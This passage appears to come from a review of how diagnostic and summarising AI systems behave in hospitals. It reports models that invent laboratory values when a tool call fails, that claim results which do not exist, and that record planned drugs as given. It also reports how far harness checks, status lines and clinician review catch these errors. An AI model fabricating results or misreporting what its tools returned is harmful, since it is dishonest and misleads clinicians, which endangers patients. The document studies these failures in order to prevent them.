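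The harness also needs to return results in a part of the conversation that the model cannot write to, so that software can always distinguish a laboratory's value from the model's own text. This makes the log check reliable, although the model can still invent a value in its summary.

The simplest way to improve how failed orders are handled is probably to have the harness recognise an empty, blacked-out or malformed value and replace the status "ok" with an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues have not tested this, but they expect it to reduce dishonest answers without any change to the model, because Gemini-2.5-Flash gave none when the tool reported an error. Outdated values need an extra rule for how old each type of result may be, since a day-old value is fine for cholesterol but not for troponin.

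Changing the prompt reduced dishonest answers. In one version, the model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and the instruction listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. This cut dishonest answers from 97 to 6 out of 688. Telling the model to verify the result without giving it a way to declare failure only reduced them to 45. The difference suggests that a general warning is less effective because the model is still instructed to answer and has no accepted way to decline.

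The effect was smaller with the prompts of existing agent software. Dishonest answers fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'. The harness can also use the status line, which takes only a few lines of code to read. When the model declared a failure, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated a value in almost half of cases, so the harness should reject any answer without a status line.

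Every tool call in the benchmark fails, so the results do not show how often the instruction would make a model declare failure when the laboratory had returned a valid value. The image model that learned to refuse blank scans also refused some valid ones. In a clinic, too many false reports of failure would lead to repeat blood tests and might teach doctors to ignore the warning.

The same approach works inside a form. If a troponin field accepts "not done" as well as a number, constrained decoding no longer forces the model to invent a number. The form should distinguish "not done" from "ordered, no result yet" and "result unreadable", because a doctor would respond differently to each.

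A model may not use an "insufficient evidence" option correctly unless the instructions define it. In *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), agents searched a patient's chart and labeled claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking sufficient evidence. One part of the study tested two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on edited records of 74 real patients. "Insufficient evidence" was the correct label in 148 cases per model, but Luna chose it in only one of them and Terra in none. After the researchers added the rules for interpreting each record's status, both models chose it in all 148 cases.

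This large improvement does not mean that the models had been inventing results before, because the correct label depended partly on benchmark conventions that they could not have known. A hospital's prompt should still state exactly which records count as a result. For example, a cancelled test is neither a positive nor a negative result.

The agents also had to cite the identifier of each record they relied on, so that ordinary code could check that the record exists and that a tool returned it during the run. Luna and Terra cited records almost perfectly. Without the status rules, Luna cited exactly the right records in 589 of 592 runs but gave fully correct answers in only 371. Checking citations therefore makes it hard for a model to invent a record, but the model can still give a wrong answer based on real records.

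Another part of the study, with 225 synthetic patients, shows why evaluators should check the search as well as the answer. Luna often failed to find the right hospital visit because it lacked information on how the record system marks a completed visit. Adding this information to the prompt raised the share of runs in which the labels, citations and searches were all correct from 40.7% to 51.3%, but Luna's accuracy on the cases with insufficient evidence fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Many of its earlier correct answers on these cases were lucky, because it had reported insufficient evidence after failing to find the visit. Once it found the visit, it misread the records.

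A stricter form of citation would stop the model from writing test values at all. The model would give only the identifiers of the results, and the harness would copy the values and times from the log into the summary. In the fabricated version of the chest-pain case, the model claimed a second troponin of 10 ng/L. It could not have cited that result by identifier, because no second troponin existed. If it had cited the first one twice, the doctor would have seen two identical values from the same minute. The model would still need some free text to explain its reasoning, and it could invent a finding there, so the harness would have to check that text separately or mark it clearly as the model's own words.

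## Observations from use in hospitals and clinics

Studies in hospitals and clinics involve real records and clinicians who rely on the output, but the systems studied can do much less on their own than a diagnostic agent. No published study appears to have observed an agent ordering tests for real patients without a clinician approving each order, and even MIRA ran in a sandboxed record system.

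In the studies below, the systems either advised clinicians or summarised records, and the clinicians placed the orders. According to Heymann (2026), a technology executive who analysed the market, the tool that OpenAI launched in September 2026 for Epic, a widely used hospital record system, can read a patient's chart but also cannot queue an order. Heymann adds that rival products can act on what they read. In their review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) argue that systems that select tests need limited permissions, auditable records and a way to hand problems to a human.

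These studies provide evidence on how often models make unsupported statements about real patients and how often clinicians notice. They cannot show when an agent would stop testing, or what it would write if a test it ordered returned no result.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The closest system to a diagnostic agent is AMIE, a conversational program from Google. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it interview 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. The patients had booked urgent care appointments and chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit, after clinic staff had determined that none needed emergency care. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

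AMIE had no access to the patients' records and could not order tests. During the conversation, it kept a working list of diagnoses and a list of missing information. Before giving its assessment, it summarised the case and asked the patient to correct any mistakes. The patient then received a tentative list of diagnoses, which the clinic also sent to the doctor or nurse practitioner.

A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it, for example if AMIE's advice might cause harm. No conversation had to be stopped, but if the true rate were 3%, about one in 20 studies of this size would still have no stops. Supervisors made remarks to three patients. They checked one for symptoms of an emergency, clarified for another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE for the third after it misread the date of a past operation and said it was still to come.

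Eight weeks after the visits, three doctors determined the final diagnoses of 98 patients from their charts. AMIE's list included the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases. Its first choice was right in 56%, which is the fairer comparison for an agent that must submit a single diagnosis. No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the patients, so the reference diagnosis was a clinician's judgement. Many of those clinicians had seen AMIE's list beforehand, which may have influenced them.

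The study also gives some evidence about early conclusions, because AMIE recorded its working diagnoses after each turn. When its final list was right, the list had usually been fairly accurate from the first turn and improved with further questions, but more questions did not help when the final list was wrong. Brodeur and colleagues note the same pattern in doctors and think it probably reflects premature closure.

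These errors are not clearly premature conclusions in the sense used for agents, because AMIE could not order the tests that might have corrected them. But AMIE's confidence rose whether its list was right or wrong and was unrelated to its accuracy, so a stopping rule based on it would probably work badly, as the agent's own stop score did in the CROS experiment. This part of the analysis is less reliable than the rest because another Gemini model judged the working lists with access to the final diagnosis.

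### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

In a larger study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined a tool and what clinicians did with its advice. Sixteen clinics in and around Nairobi used the tool from July to September 2024. When a clinician pressed a button, the software sent the notes to GPT-4o, which suggested diagnoses, tests and treatment. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations, and a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of them.

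The reviewers found hallucinations, meaning fabricated or clinically inaccurate statements, in 50 cases (3.4%). In 14 of these, the model misread a drug name or abbreviation. For example, it read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It contradicted the notes in 8 cases and misinterpreted a measurement in another 8. The reviewers' comments on the other 20 were too vague to classify.

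The example closest to a fabricated finding is a statement that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the notes did not mention hydration. An unsupported normal finding like this is easy to overlook and could persuade a clinician to skip an examination.

The reviewers found harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), more often than they found hallucination. In 37 of these cases, the model had left out an important possible diagnosis. In one case with a serious gap in reasoning, it did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. An agent that made the same omission and then diagnosed appendicitis would be concluding prematurely.

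Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. Helpful advice reduced a risk in 118 cases, or 22% of the cases in which the model offered it. At first sight, clinicians seem to have followed harmful advice much more readily than helpful advice.

Clinicians' inertia may explain much of this difference. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that the model had mostly failed to object to a mistake, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. Such a mistake stays in the final notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas good advice counts as followed only if the clinician makes a change. Clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all reviewed cases.

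Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice. However, the study had no control group, and the 2024 model had not received Kenyan treatment guidelines, so its error rate and benefit may not apply to current systems.

### A hospital tool that invents one fact in eight

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint on the use of Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patient records, in a system of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that they collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. The twelve percent in that title is a share of individual facts, not of summaries or patients.

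The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into single facts, called "atomic content units", and flags the hallucinated ones. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about 7 of the roughly 60 units in an average summary.

Physicians checked the detector on only 295 units from five summaries and agreed with it on 96.95%. If one fact in eight is invented, a detector that never flagged anything would still be right about 88% of the time, so the high agreement is limited evidence that the detector works. If all the disagreements were false alarms, the true rate of invented facts would be closer to 9%, and if they were all missed hallucinations, it would be closer to 15%. Five summaries are also too few to represent seven hospitals.

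Yesil Science describes the flagged facts as fabricated but does not say how many were test results, diagnoses or drugs, or how many were misreadings of something real. The 12% figure is therefore not a rate of fabricated test results and cannot be compared directly with the rates from laboratory experiments.

A hallucination rate per fact is easy to misread next to older studies that report the share of summaries containing any hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of 100 summaries written by GPT-4. If each summary had 60 facts and errors were independent, fewer than 1% of the facts would be hallucinated. A tool with a 42% rate per summary may therefore be more accurate than one with a much lower rate per fact.

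Epic's tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so the tool may have missed less than 94% of the information, but a decisive finding may appear in just one note. The output was also unstable. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% had the same meaning as the first version.

Omissions were the main weakness in other hospital pilots too. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* covers 62 patient charts from September 2025. Users rated 84% of the summaries highly for accuracy but scored 45% poorly for leaving out relevant information.

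A diagnostic agent that started from such a summary might repeat a test because the summary omitted the result, or rely on a fabricated result. Log matching would not catch the fabricated result if the harness treated the summary as a trusted source.

*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* shows more clearly how such inventions arise, using calls about patients with heart attacks. Several times, the referring doctor said that a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the model wrote that the patient had received it. An agent that reports a planned troponin test as completed would be making the same kind of error. The model also inferred a liver-related brain disorder, which neither doctor had named, from a patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis. The inference may well have been correct, but a later reader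 could not tell that it came from the model.

Doctors also write things that the evidence does not support. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Records averaged 0.24 fabrications for GPT-5.1, 0.26 for DeepSeek and 0.28 for physicians, with no significant difference. The models left out more than twice as much as the physicians. To find out whether a model makes its records less accurate, a hospital therefore needs to count the errors in its doctors' notes as well.

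### What clinicians catch

Hospitals usually rely on clinicians to correct a model's errors before they enter the record. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how well this works. The analysis included 117 of the 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department, and an open-weight model had drafted the discharge documents for 58 of these 117.

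Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. The other 20 errors remained in the final records, though evaluators rated none of the discrepancies in those records as seriously consequential. The numbers are small, but the difference between the two kinds of error is large. A clinician who has just treated a child will notice an invented event more easily than a wrong phrase in an otherwise correct sentence.

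Counting edits can give a misleading impression of safety. At NYU Langone Health in New York, researchers tried an AI summary tool on 100 hospital admissions. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that trainee doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of those written by physicians. But the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The trainees may have trusted the AI drafts because they were well written.

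Some pilots measure physicians' use of an agent's output better than they measure its errors. Stanford tested a summary-writing agent for ten weeks from August 2025 in a 24-bed unit, where 11 physicians received drafts by email each morning and could ignore them (Stanford University, 2026). The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro (TechTarget, *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*). epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the final notes for 57% of 384 discharges contained AI-generated text. This shows that physicians found many drafts useful, but a physician may also copy a plausible error into the final note.

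Clinicians also cannot catch errors in text they do not read. In a 90-day trial of 284 clinicians, one group had another Epic summary tool and the other did not. The clinicians with the tool interacted with only 14.2% of its 74,474 summaries, according to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026). More than half of the users raised concerns about inaccuracy or the tool's limitations. In the AMIE study, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment.

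In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened its voluntary reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). This should help hospitals learn from each other's mistakes, but it too will miss errors that nobody notices. To find those, Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited drafts with the final records. The auditor would also have to check both against the original evidence, because an error that the clinician missed appears in both.

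The results from the children's trial probably overstate how well doctors would supervise an autonomous diagnostic agent, because the clinicians there could compare the draft with their own memory of the visit. If an agent had ordered the tests itself, a doctor reading its summary could not rely on memory to check, for example, whether anyone had repeated a troponin test.
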